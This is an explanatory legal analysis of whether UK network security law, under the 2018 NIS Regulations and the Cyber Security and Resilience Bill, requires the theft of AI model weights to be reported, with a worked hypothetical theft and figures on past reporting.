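# Whether theft of AI model weights must be reported under UK network security law

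## Model weights, and how UK law decides which incidents must be reported

In the United Kingdom, organisations that run certain essential services must tell a regulator when a serious cyber security incident affects them. The duty comes from the Network and Information Systems Regulations 2018 (the 2018 Regulations), which cover electricity companies, hospitals, water suppliers and cloud computing providers, among others. The Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill (the Bill), which was still before Parliament in early December 2026, would extend the duty to more organisations and more kinds of incident.

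Ministers made the 2018 Regulations mainly with interrupted services in mind, such as a power cut or a hospital losing access to its records. But a thief can copy the files of an artificial intelligence (AI) model and leave the originals in place, so that the people who use the model notice nothing. Whether anybody must report such a theft depends on who the victim is, what the thief took and which version of the law applies.

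### Model weights and algorithmic secrets

A large AI model of the kind behind a chatbot consists mostly of a long list of numbers, which developers call weights. When a user types a question, the computer turns the text into numbers, combines them with the weights through many layers of multiplication and addition, and turns the result back into text, a word or part of a word at a time. The weights are random when training starts. The developer runs enormous amounts of text through the model and adjusts the weights slightly after each batch to improve the model's predictions. This can take months on thousands of specialised chips. The developer then saves the weights as files, and running the model means loading those files onto chips and doing the arithmetic.

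The files therefore hold the product of nearly all that expense. With suitable chips and software that fits the model's layout, anyone who copies them can run the model without paying for the training. The thief can also train the copy further, for instance to remove the refusals the developer built in. The developer cannot recall or switch off a copy on somebody else's computers.

Algorithmic secrets are the unpublished methods, code and know-how for building a model. They include how a developer filters and mixes its training data, and the settings that keep a long training run stable. A thief who has only these secrets cannot run the existing model, but with enough chips they could use the secrets to build a comparable model for less than it would otherwise cost. Algorithmic secrets take up little storage space and may sit in email, shared folders and code repositories, far from the servers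 that run the model. Some are known to staff but not written down.

Exfiltration means copying data out of a system without permission. When someone copies model weights, the owner still has them and its service keeps running, because reading a file does not alter it and the chips that answer customers' questions use weights already loaded into their own memory. A ransomware victim, by contrast, usually learns of the attack quickly, because the attacker has encrypted its files and its systems stop working. Exfiltration may leave traces only in the records of who logged in and how much data left the network, so somebody has to check those records to discover it.

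### The example theft

In a hypothetical case, a company builds a model and offers it to the public and to businesses over the internet. A group working for a foreign state breaks into the systems that hold the model's weights and copies the weights over three weeks. The group deletes nothing and takes no customer records, whose theft would trigger the separate reporting duty in data protection law. The service runs without interruption at its usual speed throughout. The company's staff discover the theft four months later.

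The amount of data sounds large, but it is small for the networks involved. Suppose the model has a trillion parameters (the usual word when counting weights) and each takes up two bytes of storage:

- 1,000,000,000,000 parameters × 2 bytes = 2 terabytes, or 16 trillion bits
- 21 days = 1,814,400 seconds
- 16 trillion bits ÷ 1,814,400 seconds = about 8.8 million bits a second, or roughly 9 megabits a second

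That is about what one or two high-definition video streams need. A large data centre has many network links of 100 gigabits a second, each of which can carry more than 11,000 times as much. Taking everything in one day would need only about 185 megabits a second, less than a fifth of one per cent of one link's capacity. The group goes slowly to avoid notice, and neither speed would slow the service. If the developer stores each parameter in one byte, as some do to save memory, these data rates halve.

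If the victim shut the service down to investigate, it would have to consider whether to report the outage, even if the law did not require it to report the theft. The example assumes that the service stays up.

Several organisations may be involved in storing and running one model's weights. The developer may rent computers from a cloud provider, which may keep its machines in another company's data centre, and an outside contractor may look after some of the systems. Attackers could break in through any of these organisations, and the legal position depends on which one. It may also change if they take algorithmic secrets instead of weights.

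### What the 2018 Regulations are for

The 2018 Regulations put a European Union directive into UK law. According to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill Explanatory Notes* (2025), the directive aimed to spread good security practice in the sectors that the economy and society most depend on. The main duties of organisations within the regime are to take "appropriate and proportionate" measures to secure the network and information systems behind their services, and to report incidents that significantly disrupt those services.

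The government's factsheet *Summary of the Bill*, updated in June 2026, describes the regime as concerned with the systems an organisation needs "to keep the service running". The cause of an incident matters less than its effect, so power cuts, equipment failure, human error and physical damage count as well as hacking.

This emphasis on continuity makes it harder to argue that the example theft must be reported, because every service keeps running. But the government's factsheet describes network and information systems as including computers, software and the digital data they use or share. Model weights on a server are data of that sort, so an attack on the weights is arguably an attack on part of the system.

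The government's examples of why reform is needed also include both disruption and loss of secrecy. In June 2024 a cyber attack on a supplier of pathology services to the National Health Service (NHS) led to more than 11,000 postponed appointments and procedures and contributed to a patient's death. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology also cites a 2024 attack on a firm that ran payroll for the Ministry of Defence, which exposed the records of more than 270,000 serving personnel, reservists and veterans. This second example carries limited legal weight, because explanatory notes are not part of a bill and Parliament does not endorse them, but it suggests that the departments behind the Bill were thinking of more than outages.

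### Who is regulated, and by whom

"Regulated person" is the general term for an organisation with duties under the regime. The 2018 Regulations created two kinds: operators of essential services and relevant digital service providers. The Bill adds managed service providers and critical suppliers, and expands the list of essential services.

| Regulated person | Who falls within it | Source of the duty | Regulator |
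|---|---|---|---|
| Operator of essential services | Providers of listed services in energy, transport, health, drinking water and digital infrastructure (such as internet exchange points) | 2018 Regulations | A government department or sector body, for example Ofgem for electricity and Ofcom for digital infrastructure |
| Operator of essential services (additions) | Data centres above a size threshold; large load controllers, which remotely manage the electricity demand of appliances and car chargers | The Bill | Ofcom for data centres; the energy department and Ofgem for load controllers in Great Britain |
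| Relevant digital service provider | Cloud computing services, online marketplaces and search engines that meet the size and other conditions | 2018 Regulations | The Information Commission, successor to the Information Commissioner |
| Managed service provider | Medium and large firms that run IT systems for other organisations | The Bill | The Information Commission |
| Critical supplier | A supplier that a regulator designates because disruption to it could spread through essential or digital services | The Bill | The regulator that designates it |

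Twelve regulators share the work, and in some sectors the regulator differs between England, Wales, Scotland and Northern Ireland. The government defends this arrangement by arguing that risks differ between sectors, since an energy company depends on turbines and gas pipes while a cloud provider depends almost entirely on ordinary computing. This has led to uneven practice, which an official review of the Regulations criticised in 2020. For AI models, the most relevant regulators are likely to be Ofcom, which covers data centres across the whole country, and the Information Commission. A single theft could concern both if the thief went through a cloud provider's systems and those of the data centre that housed them.

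No row of the table covers AI developers as such. The list is deliberately narrow. In a speech on the Bill recorded by Westminster Brief, the government's speaker said that it regulates "only where we must" and called the Regulations "a targeted security intervention". A House of Lords committee found that the Bill would set useful baseline requirements but was limited in scope, and urged ministers to widen it (Martin, 2026, *British government ‘complacent’ on cyber threats from hostile states, peers warn*). The Bill also does not cover most of the public sector.

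The Bill would let ministers extend the regime to more sectors later through secondary legislation, which is rules that ministers can make under an existing Act without needing a new one. The power is for activities essential to the economy or to the day-to-day functioning of society, so a government that wanted to add AI developers would have to show that their work had become essential in that sense.

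### The three questions

Whether the victim of the example theft must report it under this regime comes down to three questions:

1. Is the victim a regulated person?
2. Is the event an "incident"?
3. Is the incident notifiable?

The answer to each question must be yes. Many serious attacks fail at the first question because the victim has no duties under the regime. Food retailers, for example, are outside it, even if an attack empties their shelves for a month. Regulated companies do not have to report every serious attack either, because the regime covers only the systems that a regulated service relies on. A company that sells cloud computing and also develops AI models may be regulated for its cloud business but have research computers or office systems that the cloud service does not depend on.

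In the legislation, an "incident" is an event that harms the security of network and information systems, and the Bill defines it more broadly than current law does. Whether the example theft counts depends on what "security" covers. The group has badly harmed the systems' security if that includes keeping their data confidential, but has not harmed it if security means only that the systems keep working.

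Regulated persons must report only incidents that are serious enough, and each kind of regulated person has its own test of seriousness. At present, these tests mainly concern disruption that has already happened. The *Summary of the Bill* gives the example of criminals who break into a hospital's systems and wait, planning to lock the staff out later and demand money. Under the current rules, the hospital need not tell the regulator until they lock the staff out. As Business Quarter's *Cyber notification rules raise communications challenges* (2026) explains, the Bill would extend reporting to significant incidents that affect the security of systems without immediately disrupting services. An organisation would have to send a first notification within 24 hours and a fuller report within 72, with copies to the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), part of the intelligence agency GCHQ.

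The hospital case only partly resembles the example theft. The criminals in the hospital case have not yet carried out their plan and could still harm patients, whereas the group that copied the weights has finished and may never touch the victim's systems again. A regulator could reason that an intruder able to remove two terabytes unseen could probably also have deleted or altered the files, and that such access was itself a threat to the service. The victim could answer that four months of uninterrupted service prove otherwise. Which argument succeeds depends on the exact wording of each test, and on whether the test counts harm outside the service, such as a foreign state gaining a powerful model.

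Past reporting gives little reason to expect organisations to report doubtful cases. Across all sectors, regulated organisations reported 13 incidents under the 2018 Regulations in 2019, 12 in 2020 and 22 in 2021. The NCSC dealt with 429 cyber incidents in the year before September 2025 and classed 204 of them as nationally significant. The figures are not directly comparable, because the NCSC helps victims throughout the economy and the years differ. The high reporting threshold partly explains the low numbers, but some organisations also seem not to have reported incidents when they had to. Regulators complained that they had read about several high-profile incidents in the press without receiving the details that the law already required.

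### The Bill's passage and the start of the new duties

The government introduced the Bill in the House of Commons on 12 November 2025. UK Parliament's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* page dates the second reading to 6 January 2026 and the report stage and third reading to 16 June, when the Bill passed without a vote (Valerie Vaz MP, 2026). The House of Lords gave it a second reading on 14 July and began its committee stage on 1 September. The Lords' report stage followed on 26 October and their third reading on 2 November. Martin reported that the Lords defeated the government twice in October, voting for regular reviews of the legislation and for a register of foreign powers that threaten the country's cyber security; MPs had voted down such a register in June. On 24 November the Commons considered the Lords' amendments and rejected one of them, Amendment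 108, by 260 votes to 98 (Ayes and Noes, 2026). The Bill was due back in the Lords on 7 December. It can become law only when both Houses have agreed on one text and it has received Royal Assent, the monarch's formal approval.

The new reporting duties will not take effect at Royal Assent. A few parts of the Bill, including the ministers' power to make further rules, take effect that day, and others two months later. The provisions on incident reporting, data centres, managed and digital service providers and critical suppliers need secondary legislation before they take effect. The *Summary of the Bill* gives no date for this but lists the steps: a consultation in 2026, a government response, regulations laid before Parliament, and then a period for businesses to adjust. On 19 October 2026 the government tabled an amendment on AI cyber security incidents. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to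 enhance protections against AI cyber threats* reported that this also depends on later regulations and on consultation with industry.

The Bill had still not passed in December 2026, so given that order of events, the new duties cannot start before 2027. Until they start, a victim that discovers the example theft must work out its obligations from the 2018 Regulations as they stand.

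## The theft under the regulations in force since 2018

An event is an incident under regulation 1(2) of the *Network and Information Systems Regulations 2018* only if it has "an actual adverse effect" on security. Regulation 1(3)(g) defines security as the ability of network and information systems to resist actions that compromise "the availability, authenticity, integrity or confidentiality of stored or transmitted or processed data", or of the related services.

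This definition of security covers the confidentiality of stored data, so the example theft is already an incident. The weights were stored in files on the victim's servers, and people with no right to the files copied them. The loss of confidentiality is enough, even though the files are still accurate and the service never stopped, because the definition joins its four terms with "or". The word "actual" excludes near misses, such as an attack that a firewall blocks. The Bill would add events that are merely capable of causing harm, but the example theft is covered without that change because the copying happened.

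A lawyer for the victim would be unlikely to succeed in arguing that the theft did not reduce security. Security in this sense is an ability to resist attack, and a thief who gets past a weak defence has arguably revealed the weakness without making it worse. But *Incident reporting*, guidance from the Information Commissioner's Office (the predecessor of the Information Commission), treats the definition as broadly in line with a standard American one, which covers any occurrence that "actually or imminently jeopardizes" the confidentiality of information. Intruders who copy files for three weeks have also usually stolen passwords or installed software, which leaves the systems less able to resist the next attempt.

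Whether the victim must report the incident depends on the test of seriousness for its kind of organisation.

### Operators of essential services

AI development is not a listed essential service, so an example for this part of the law needs a different victim. Suppose an electricity network company has trained its own model to forecast demand, and the group copies the model's weights from the company's control systems without interrupting anyone's power supply.

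Regulation 11 requires an operator to notify its regulator of any incident with "a significant impact on the continuity of the essential service" that it provides. To judge how significant the impact is, the operator must have regard to three factors:

- **Users affected by the disruption of the service.** No customer lost power, so the number is zero.
- **Duration of the incident.** The copying took three weeks. If the intruders kept their access until the company discovered them, the incident lasted for months.
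- **Geographical area affected.** No area lost its supply.

Only the duration of the incident favours notification, and only weakly, because the factors measure the size of an impact on continuity and a long duration does not by itself create one. Regulation 11 does not describe the list as complete, so an operator could perhaps consider other matters. Those would still have to bear on the continuity of the electricity supply, which a foreign state's gain from having the model does not.

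Government guidance takes the same approach. According to the Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport's *Security of Network and Information Systems* (2018), an event has an impact on a service if it "disrupts or interferes with the service itself", and operators must report it when the "interruption or reduction in services" exceeds a threshold. The disruption can start in a system that does not run the service directly, such as billing, but it must affect the service.

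Each regulator sets the thresholds for its own sector. For health care in England, they include any excess death or casualty and more than 50 patients at risk of clinical harm (Ali and Hicks, *On The Effectiveness of the UK NIS Regulations as a Mandatory Cybersecurity Reporting Regime*, 2026). The drinking water threshold is looser in one respect, because it covers an incident that directly affects the production and delivery of clean water even if no customer notices (The Record, *UK drinking water supplies disrupted by record number of undisclosed cyber incidents*, 2024). Copying a file from a water treatment works would not meet even this threshold unless it affected production or delivery.

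Ministers accept that the present duty leaves out thefts of this kind. TheyWorkForYou's *Clause 15* (2026) reproduces a debate of 10 February 2026 in the committee of MPs examining the Bill. Kanishka Narayan, a junior minister at the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, said it "cannot be right" that organisations need not report two kinds of event today. The first is a ransomware gang taking confidential data without immediately affecting the service, and the second is a hostile intruder waiting inside a network, able to cause serious disruption later, for example to drinking water.

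The ransomware example is very close to the example theft. The main difference is that a ransomware gang reveals itself by demanding money, while a state that wants a model has strong reason to stay hidden. A minister's remark in 2026 agrees with the guidance the government published when the 2018 regulations were new, but it does not settle what the regulations mean.

### Whether "continuity" could have a wider meaning

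The best argument for a wider reading is that the definition of an incident covers breaches of confidentiality, which would be odd if ministers wanted only interruptions to be reported.

The definition's reference to confidentiality has a purpose even if regulation 11 covers only disruption, because other regulations also rely on the definition. Regulation 10 requires operators to manage risks to the security of their systems, including the loss of confidential data. Regulation 15 allows a regulator to demand information about events that it reasonably believes have harmed security, or could harm it. If the energy regulator read about the stolen forecasting model in a newspaper, it could require the company to explain what had happened, even though the company had no duty to report the theft.

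The word "interferes" in the 2018 guidance also offers some support for notification, but it is weak. A group that spends three weeks inside an electricity company's control systems has interfered in some sense, but the guidance refers to interference with the service itself, and by its own terms it is not binding. The argument would be stronger if the copying had slowed the control room's software.

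One could also treat security as part of the service, so that a service whose secrets have leaked has not continued as before. This reading is hard to reconcile with the factors in regulation 11, which include the number of users affected by "disruption". Regulation 10 also uses "continuity" in the ordinary sense when it requires operators to limit the impact of incidents so that services keep running.

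The strongest evidence against the wider reading is that regulation 11 mentions neither national security nor the effect on economic and societal activities. Regulation 8 requires a regulator to consider, among other matters, the likely consequences for national security before it designates an organisation that falls below the usual size threshold. Regulation 12, on digital services, includes the effect on economic and societal activities. The same ministers made all three provisions at the same time, so it is difficult to read national security into regulation 11.

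Official descriptions of the duty have not always been so precise. The Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport's *Second Post Implementation Review of the Network and Information Systems Regulations 2018* (2022) at one point describes a duty to notify any incident that adversely affects the security of the relevant systems, subject to thresholds. Elsewhere, it describes the reporting duties as "currently limited to incidents that impact on service" and lists a proposal to extend them.

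Some organisations report more than the narrow reading requires. Scottish health boards reported 34 incidents in 2024, of which seven concerned cyber security. Five of the seven arose from one event at a supplier, SMS-Teknik, in which data was accidentally exposed during routine exercises, according to the Scottish Government's *Information collected under Network and Information Systems (NIS) Regulations 2018*. Ali and Hicks instead describe it as a breach in which attackers left a ransom note. On either account, the main harm seems to have been a loss of confidentiality. Another of the seven posed no obvious threat to anyone's treatment. It involved an infected plugin on a corporate website, which produced links to adult content and a program that mined cryptocurrency.

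These reports show that a regulator will accept news of a data leak, but not that the boards had to report it. The Drinking Water Inspectorate's *Guidance on the Implementation of the Network and Information Systems (NIS) Regulations* (2025) separates voluntary from required reports fairly clearly. The Inspectorate, which regulates water companies in England and Wales, asks them to report a broader range of incidents than regulation 11 covers. Only incidents that meet the regulation 11 definition count towards the national statistics it sends to the NCSC.

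Operators must "have regard to" such guidance, so a water company would need a good reason to ignore the broader request. But the regulator can enforce the duty to notify under regulation 11(1) only for a "NIS incident", which regulation 11 defines by its impact on continuity of service. Guidance cannot change that definition. If thieves only copied the weights of a model held by an operator of essential services, the operator would very probably have no duty to report the theft.

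### Cloud providers and other digital services

The result is less certain for relevant digital service providers. Regulation 12 requires them to report any incident with "a substantial impact on the provision" of their cloud computing service, online marketplace or search engine. In judging the impact, they must consider the number of users affected, especially those who rely on the service to provide their own, the incident's duration, the area affected, the extent of the disruption and the effect on economic and societal activities.

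This test explicitly includes confidentiality. According to the ICO, a provider measures the extent of a disruption by whether the incident has impaired the availability, authenticity, integrity or confidentiality of data or services. A cloud customer pays for storage that other people cannot read, so a provider that lets a stranger copy a customer's files has failed to provide part of the service, even if the customer can still open them.

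Narayan's account of the current law was therefore a little too broad. The minister described service continuity as the test for organisations in general, but a digital service provider may have to report a large enough theft of data even if it does not interrupt service.

A provider should treat an incident's impact as substantial if the incident meets any one of four thresholds set by the ICO. These replaced thresholds from European legislation. *Amendments to the Security of Network and Information Systems Regulations* (Allnutt, 2022) sets out the four in full and dates the change to 12 January 2022. The last column of the table applies the ICO's thresholds to a version of the example theft in which the group copies the weights from a cloud provider's storage and the only customer affected is the AI developer that owns the weights.

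| Kind of harm | Threshold | Theft of one customer's weights |
|---|---|---|
| Availability | More than 750,000 user-hours of lost service in the UK | Not met, because no service was lost |
| Integrity, authenticity or confidentiality | A loss affecting more than 15,000 users in the UK | Not met, because the loss affected one user |
| Risk | A risk to public safety, public security or of loss of life | Arguable |
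| Material damage | More than £850,000 of damage to at least one user in the UK | Arguable, and the best ground for notification |

A user-hour is one UK user without the service for one hour. An outage would exceed the availability threshold if it affected more than 750,000 users for an hour, or more than 31,250 users for a day. No user loses the service in the example theft, so its total is zero user-hours.

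The confidentiality threshold, the obvious one for stolen data, is based on the number of UK users affected, regardless of the data's value. Stealing the country's most valuable model from a single customer would not cross it, even though stealing one file from each of 15,001 UK users would.

The developer may have millions of users of its own, and the provider would have to consider whether they count. Under the rules that the ICO cites, a provider can estimate the number affected from its contracts or from past traffic. The developer's users have no contract with the cloud provider, so an estimate from contracts would count only the developer. An estimate from traffic might include users whose questions pass through the provider's machines, but the loss of confidentiality must have affected them, and the group took no information about them. If the group had broken into a shared system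 and exposed thousands of customers' files, the total could be much higher.

The risk threshold is not numerical. A case for notification could be that a foreign state might remove a powerful model's safeguards and use it to plan cyber attacks, which is a risk to public security. The threshold does not require the risk to come from an outage. The provider could reply that the ICO's thresholds only help to interpret regulation 12, which concerns the provision of its service, and that what a thief later does with a copy is too remote from that. The strength of the case would also depend on the model, since a state that stole an ordinary translation model would create little risk, while one that stole a leading model good at finding software flaws might create a great deal.

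Material damage is more promising because harm to one user is enough. If the developer spent £100 million on training, the £850,000 threshold is less than one per cent of that sum, and the costs of the investigation and one cancelled licensing deal could exceed it. But the ICO's guidance does not define material damage. It explains a related factor in the legislation as significant losses to users "in relation to health, safety or damage to property". If the threshold has the same limits, the developer would have to show that copying a file damages property, which is difficult when the original is intact. If ordinary financial loss is enough, the theft would probably qualify.

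The damage must also be to a user in the UK. The theft of an American developer's weights from a British cloud provider might therefore not meet this threshold, however large the loss. If the cloud provider had built the model itself, the loss would be the provider's rather than a user's.

A provider may not know enough to make these judgements. Regulation 12 applies the duty only if the provider has access to the information it needs to assess whether the impact is substantial, and the ICO's guidance confirms that providers need not collect information they cannot access. A provider that sees two terabytes leave a customer's storage cannot necessarily tell a valuable model from a routine backup. It would find it harder to rely on this lack of information once the customer explained what the files were.

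The thresholds are guidance, and a provider is only required to have regard to them. In practice, a provider that did not report an incident that met a threshold would have to explain why its regulator was wrong. For a theft from one UK customer with a large provable loss, the safer course is to notify. Whether the provider has a duty to do so is still uncertain, and depends on the customer's financial loss, not on the sensitivity of the stolen AI model.

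### What organisations have reported

Past reporting fits this reading of the law. Regulators received 47 reports between 2019 and 2021, under a regime that covered 605 organisations by the time of the 2022 review. Even in 2021, the year with the most reports, they received fewer than one for every 27 organisations.

The review found that the Regulations were "not effective at capturing the right cyber incidents". It attributed this partly to the definition of a reportable incident, which left the NCSC with limited information. Some organisations also seemed reluctant to report for fear of a fine. The maximum fine is £17 million, although as of April 2022 Allnutt knew of none imposed under the Regulations.

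Ali and Hicks used freedom of information requests to collect the figures for 2024. They counted 103 reports, of which 30 concerned cyber security. Scottish health boards and organisations in Northern Ireland made 67 of the 103, while the energy sector in Great Britain made none. Some of the reports were voluntary, including three of the four that Ofcom told Ali and Hicks it had received. Ofcom's *Freedom of Information request* (2024), an earlier reply to a different request, listed two reports above the threshold for the same year, rather than the one in its reply to Ali and Hicks. It listed only three such reports since 2018, and eleven voluntary ones.

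Digital service providers also report few incidents, although their reporting test covers confidentiality. The ICO (2024) received 37 reports between 2020 and November 2024 and considered 18 of them genuine incidents under the Regulations. Two of the 18 fell below the mandatory threshold and another belonged with a different regulator, which leaves 15 in almost five years. The ICO had 169 registered providers at the time of the 2022 review and estimated that up to 1,200 might qualify, so some companies may not have reported incidents because they did not know they had to.

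Ali and Hicks compared their 30 cyber reports with the 89 incidents that the NCSC classed as significant or highly significant in the year to August 2024. They estimated that around two-thirds of such incidents might not reach regulators under the 2018 Regulations. The comparison is only rough, as with the earlier NCSC figures. The NCSC also counted 347 data exfiltration incidents in the same year, which may be a more relevant figure for data theft.

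No regulator described any of its incidents as espionage, the closest match to the example theft, and all five cyber incidents that met the health threshold in England were ransomware attacks. By contrast, Ali and Hicks found five cases of espionage among 14 attacks described in advisories that the US cyber security agency and its allies published in 2024. The comparison cannot show how much spying goes unreported, because the agencies choose which attacks to publicise and British regulators withheld details for rail and water. But the difference is consistent with a reporting duty that depends on disruption, which spies try to avoid.

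The water industry provides the clearest examples of intrusions that fell outside the duty to report. Between January 2024 and October 2025, the Drinking Water Inspectorate received 15 reports from suppliers, according to The Record's *Hackers are attacking Britain's drinking water suppliers* (2025). Five concerned cyber attacks on systems outside the scope of the Regulations. None affected the safe supply of water. The companies shared the information voluntarily because they considered it relevant to the supply's resilience.

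The Inspectorate told The Record that the other ten reports were operational problems unrelated to cyber security. It told Ali and Hicks that in 2024 alone there were three cyber incidents within the scope of the Regulations and five below the threshold. The two sets of figures are hard to reconcile, but both include attacks that the companies had no duty to report.

The Record observed in 2024 that the thresholds measure the effect on the service, not how far intruders got into a network or whether they could have disrupted it. Its 2025 article cited Volt Typhoon, a hacking campaign in which intruders established themselves in infrastructure networks for possible later use. A British water supplier that found the same intruders in its systems would have no legal duty to tell the Inspectorate unless they disrupted the service.

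## Weights stolen from a cloud or managed service provider

Clause 15 of the Bill changes both what counts as an incident and which incidents organisations must report. At present, an incident must have an "actual" adverse effect on security. The Bill deletes "actual" and adds events merely "capable of having" such an effect. It also extends the definition to events that harm the "operation" of systems, even if their security is intact.

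The example theft is already an incident under the current definition, so the new reporting tests matter more to a cloud provider or an outside contractor than any change to that definition.

This wording comes from the Bill as UK Parliament published it in November 2025. The final Act may differ, because UK Parliament reprinted the Bill in February, May and June 2026 and the Lords amended it in the autumn. UK Parliament's *Running List of All Amendments in Grand Committee* (2026) includes a proposal by Baroness Neville-Jones to replace "capable of having" with "likely to have", and another to remove "could have had" from the separate test for data centres. Both phrases were still on the same page and line as in the original print, which suggests that Clause 15 reached the Lords largely intact. Replacing "capable of having" would not affect the example theft, which is an incident even without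 those words.

### The two conditions for reporting

New regulation 11 applies to operators of essential services other than data centres, and new regulation 12A to relevant digital service providers, including cloud companies. An incident is notifiable under either regulation only if it meets two conditions:

1. **Effect on systems.** The incident has affected, or is affecting, the operation or security of the systems behind the service.
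2. **Impact in the UK.** The incident has had a significant impact somewhere in the UK, is having one now or is likely to have one, judged by a list of factors.

The list has five factors for essential services and seven for digital services. The table's last column shows how they apply to the theft of one AI developer's weights from a cloud provider's storage.

| Factor | Essential services | Digital services | Theft from a cloud provider |
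|---|---|---|---|
| Extent of disruption to the service | Yes | Yes | None |
| Number of users affected | Yes | Yes | One, the AI developer |
| Duration of the incident | Yes | Yes | At least three weeks |
| Geographical area affected | Yes | Yes | Hard to apply to a copied file |
| Whether the confidentiality, authenticity, integrity or availability of data relating to users is compromised | Yes | Yes | Yes, if the weights are data relating to the developer |
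| Impact on users' own network and information systems | No | Yes | Some, because the thief can study the model that the developer still runs |
| Impact on the economy or the day-to-day functioning of society | No | Yes | Depends on the model and on what the thief does with it |

For digital services, the current test is an incident's impact on the provision of the service. The Bill would replace this with the incident's impact in the UK. It would then be much harder for a cloud provider to argue that a foreign state's later use of stolen weights is too remote to count, because regulation 12A does not limit the test to impact on the service.

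The Bill also makes compromised data a separate factor. The Information Commissioner's Office already counts a loss of confidentiality, but only as a kind of disruption. For essential services the factor is new, and users could be counted as affected even without a disruption.

The Bill does not specify how much each factor counts or set minimum values, but ministers intend to do both through thresholds in secondary legislation. The lists of factors in regulations 11 and 12A also appear to be closed. Clause 12, on critical suppliers, requires regulators to have regard "in particular" to certain matters, which leaves room for others, but regulations 11 and 12A contain no such words. Neither list includes national security, although other parts of the Bill refer to it expressly, so a foreign state's gain from a theft would count only through one of the listed factors.

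On 5 February 2026, opposition MPs tried to add a factor about AI. Their amendment, which TheyWorkForYou reproduces, covered incidents in which machine-learning systems failed in ways new to the sector. It would have done little to make the example theft reportable, because the stolen model has not failed.

### Why "capable of" does not mean that near misses are reportable

Some descriptions of the Bill confuse its wider definition of an incident with the reporting test. Ben Spencer, the Conservative shadow minister for science, innovation and technology, told the Commons committee on 10 February 2026 that incidents merely capable of having an adverse effect "must also be reported". In the same speech, reproduced on TheyWorkForYou, he quoted a warning from the trade association techUK that regulators would receive large numbers of trivial reports. techUK argued that any phishing email, a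 message meant to trick staff into handing over passwords or opening harmful files, is technically "capable of" having a significant impact on an organisation with poor defences.

This confuses two provisions. "Capable of" appears in the definition of an incident, but an incident must be reported only if it has had, is having or is likely to have a significant impact. Suppose an employee receives a phishing email and deletes it. The email could have led to a stolen password, so it may well be an incident under the new definition. But it has not affected the operation or security of any system and is unlikely to have a significant impact in the UK, so the employer need not report it. Narayan, the minister, confirmed that unsuccessful phishing emails would not be reportable. Business Quarter avoids the mistake by describing the wider duty as a duty to report significant incidents.

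An opposition proposal on ransomware had the same problem. It would have added ransomware attacks to the definition of an incident, and Spencer said the intention was to have every such attack on a regulated organisation reported, whatever its severity. But the proposal did not change the reporting tests, so victims would still have had to report only the attacks that met both conditions.

The wider definition does have effects elsewhere. The data centre test covers incidents that could have had a significant impact, and cloud providers have a duty to prevent incidents, separate from their duty to report them.

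### Applying the test to a cloud provider

Suppose the group copies the weights from storage that the developer rents from a large cloud company. The company's service must first meet the Bill's definition of a cloud computing service, which is remote access to a pool of shareable computing resources that can be supplied on demand and can grow or shrink automatically. The company need not be established in the UK if it provides the service there, but micro and small enterprises are exempt.

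Ordinary cloud storage easily fits this definition. A developer's contract to rent a fixed cluster of chips for several years fits less well, because the developer does not call up the chips on demand and their number does not change. A regulator could argue that the definition depends on what the service can do, and that the provider could offer the same machines to other customers by the hour. If that argument failed, the provider would have no duty under regulation 12A for that contract.

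Whether the theft affected the provider's systems depends on how the group got in. If it broke into the storage system itself, or stole an administrator's password from the provider, the theft plainly affected the security of systems behind the service. If the group used a password stolen from one of the developer's engineers, the provider has a better argument that its systems were not affected, because the storage system worked as designed when it accepted a valid login, and the security failure was the customer's. But the 2018 Regulations define security to include the confidentiality of stored data, and the weights were stored on the provider's machines. The Bill does not deal directly with thefts that use a customer's password, although this is an obvious way to steal weights.

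The duty also applies only once the provider "is aware" that a notifiable incident has occurred. The Bill removes the current exemption for providers that lack the information to judge an incident's impact, but the new wording may have a similar effect. An incident is notifiable only if its impact is significant, so a provider that did not know what the copied files were could still say it was unaware of a notifiable incident.

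### Are model weights "data relating to users"?

The AI developer is a user of the cloud service because it rents the storage. It is harder to say whether its weights are data relating to the developer.

On a narrow reading, data relates to a user only if it is about that user, such as a name, a payment record or a login history. Model weights are numbers that encode patterns learned from text, and they contain little or nothing about the company that trained them. The wording gives this reading some support, because the existing definition of security refers to "stored or transmitted or processed data" without mentioning users, and the drafters chose a more limited phrase for the list of factors.

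But the phrase also has a purpose on a wider reading, because it separates users' data from the provider's own. A theft of files that customers had stored would count under this factor, but a theft of the cloud company's payroll or internal emails would not. The factor also covers availability and integrity. On the narrow reading, a fault that destroyed every file customers had stored but spared their account details would cause no loss of data relating to users, which would be a strange result for a law about cloud computing.

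Clause 16 supports the same reading. It requires cloud providers to notify customers whom a reported incident is likely to harm, and providers must consider, among other things, whether data "relating to the customer" is likely to be compromised. Narayan explained that a compromised provider could expose its customers' systems, data or services, and that customers need to know so that they can protect themselves. A notice that mentioned leaked invoices but omitted the theft of the customer's most valuable files would not let the customer do that. The Bill also does not limit data "relating to the customer" to personal data, and many users of cloud services are companies.

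The wider reading is therefore better, and on that reading the theft compromised the confidentiality of data relating to a user. But if the cloud company trained the model itself, the weights would be its own data, and this factor would apply only if they revealed something about users. That could happen, for example, if the company had trained the model on customers' conversations and the model could reproduce parts of them.

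### One user against the wider economy

The theft affected one user and disrupted nothing. A provider that wanted to avoid reporting would rely on those two facts and on the Information Commissioner's Office's guidance, which sets a threshold of more than 15,000 UK users for lost confidentiality. But that guidance is on the current test, and regulation 12A contains no minimum number of users.

An incident that affected only one customer would still be significant if that customer processed card payments for half the country's shops. The factor on the economy and society allows a regulator to consider such a customer's importance. The question is whether an AI developer is important in a similar way.

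The direct financial loss is weak evidence of a significant impact. If training cost £100 million, that is about 0.003 per cent of a national economy of roughly £3 trillion a year. A loss of this size is relevant because the factor refers to "any impact" on the economy, but the impact of the incident as a whole must still be significant. The indirect loss could be larger, because a foreign competitor would not have to recover the cost of training and could offer the same model at a lower price. The British developer might then lose customers and investment over several years. A provider would find the indirect loss hard to estimate in the first days after discovering the theft, when its initial report would be due.

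The theft would not immediately affect the day-to-day functioning of society, but it could do so later if the thief removed the model's safeguards and used it to attack British hospitals or banks. The Bill counts future effects only if they are likely. Courts have read "likely" in other laws to mean either more probable than not or a real possibility, depending on the context. Which meaning applies could determine whether the theft must be reported, because a cloud provider will rarely have evidence of what a foreign intelligence service intends. As with the current threshold for risks to public security, it would also depend on what the stolen model can do.

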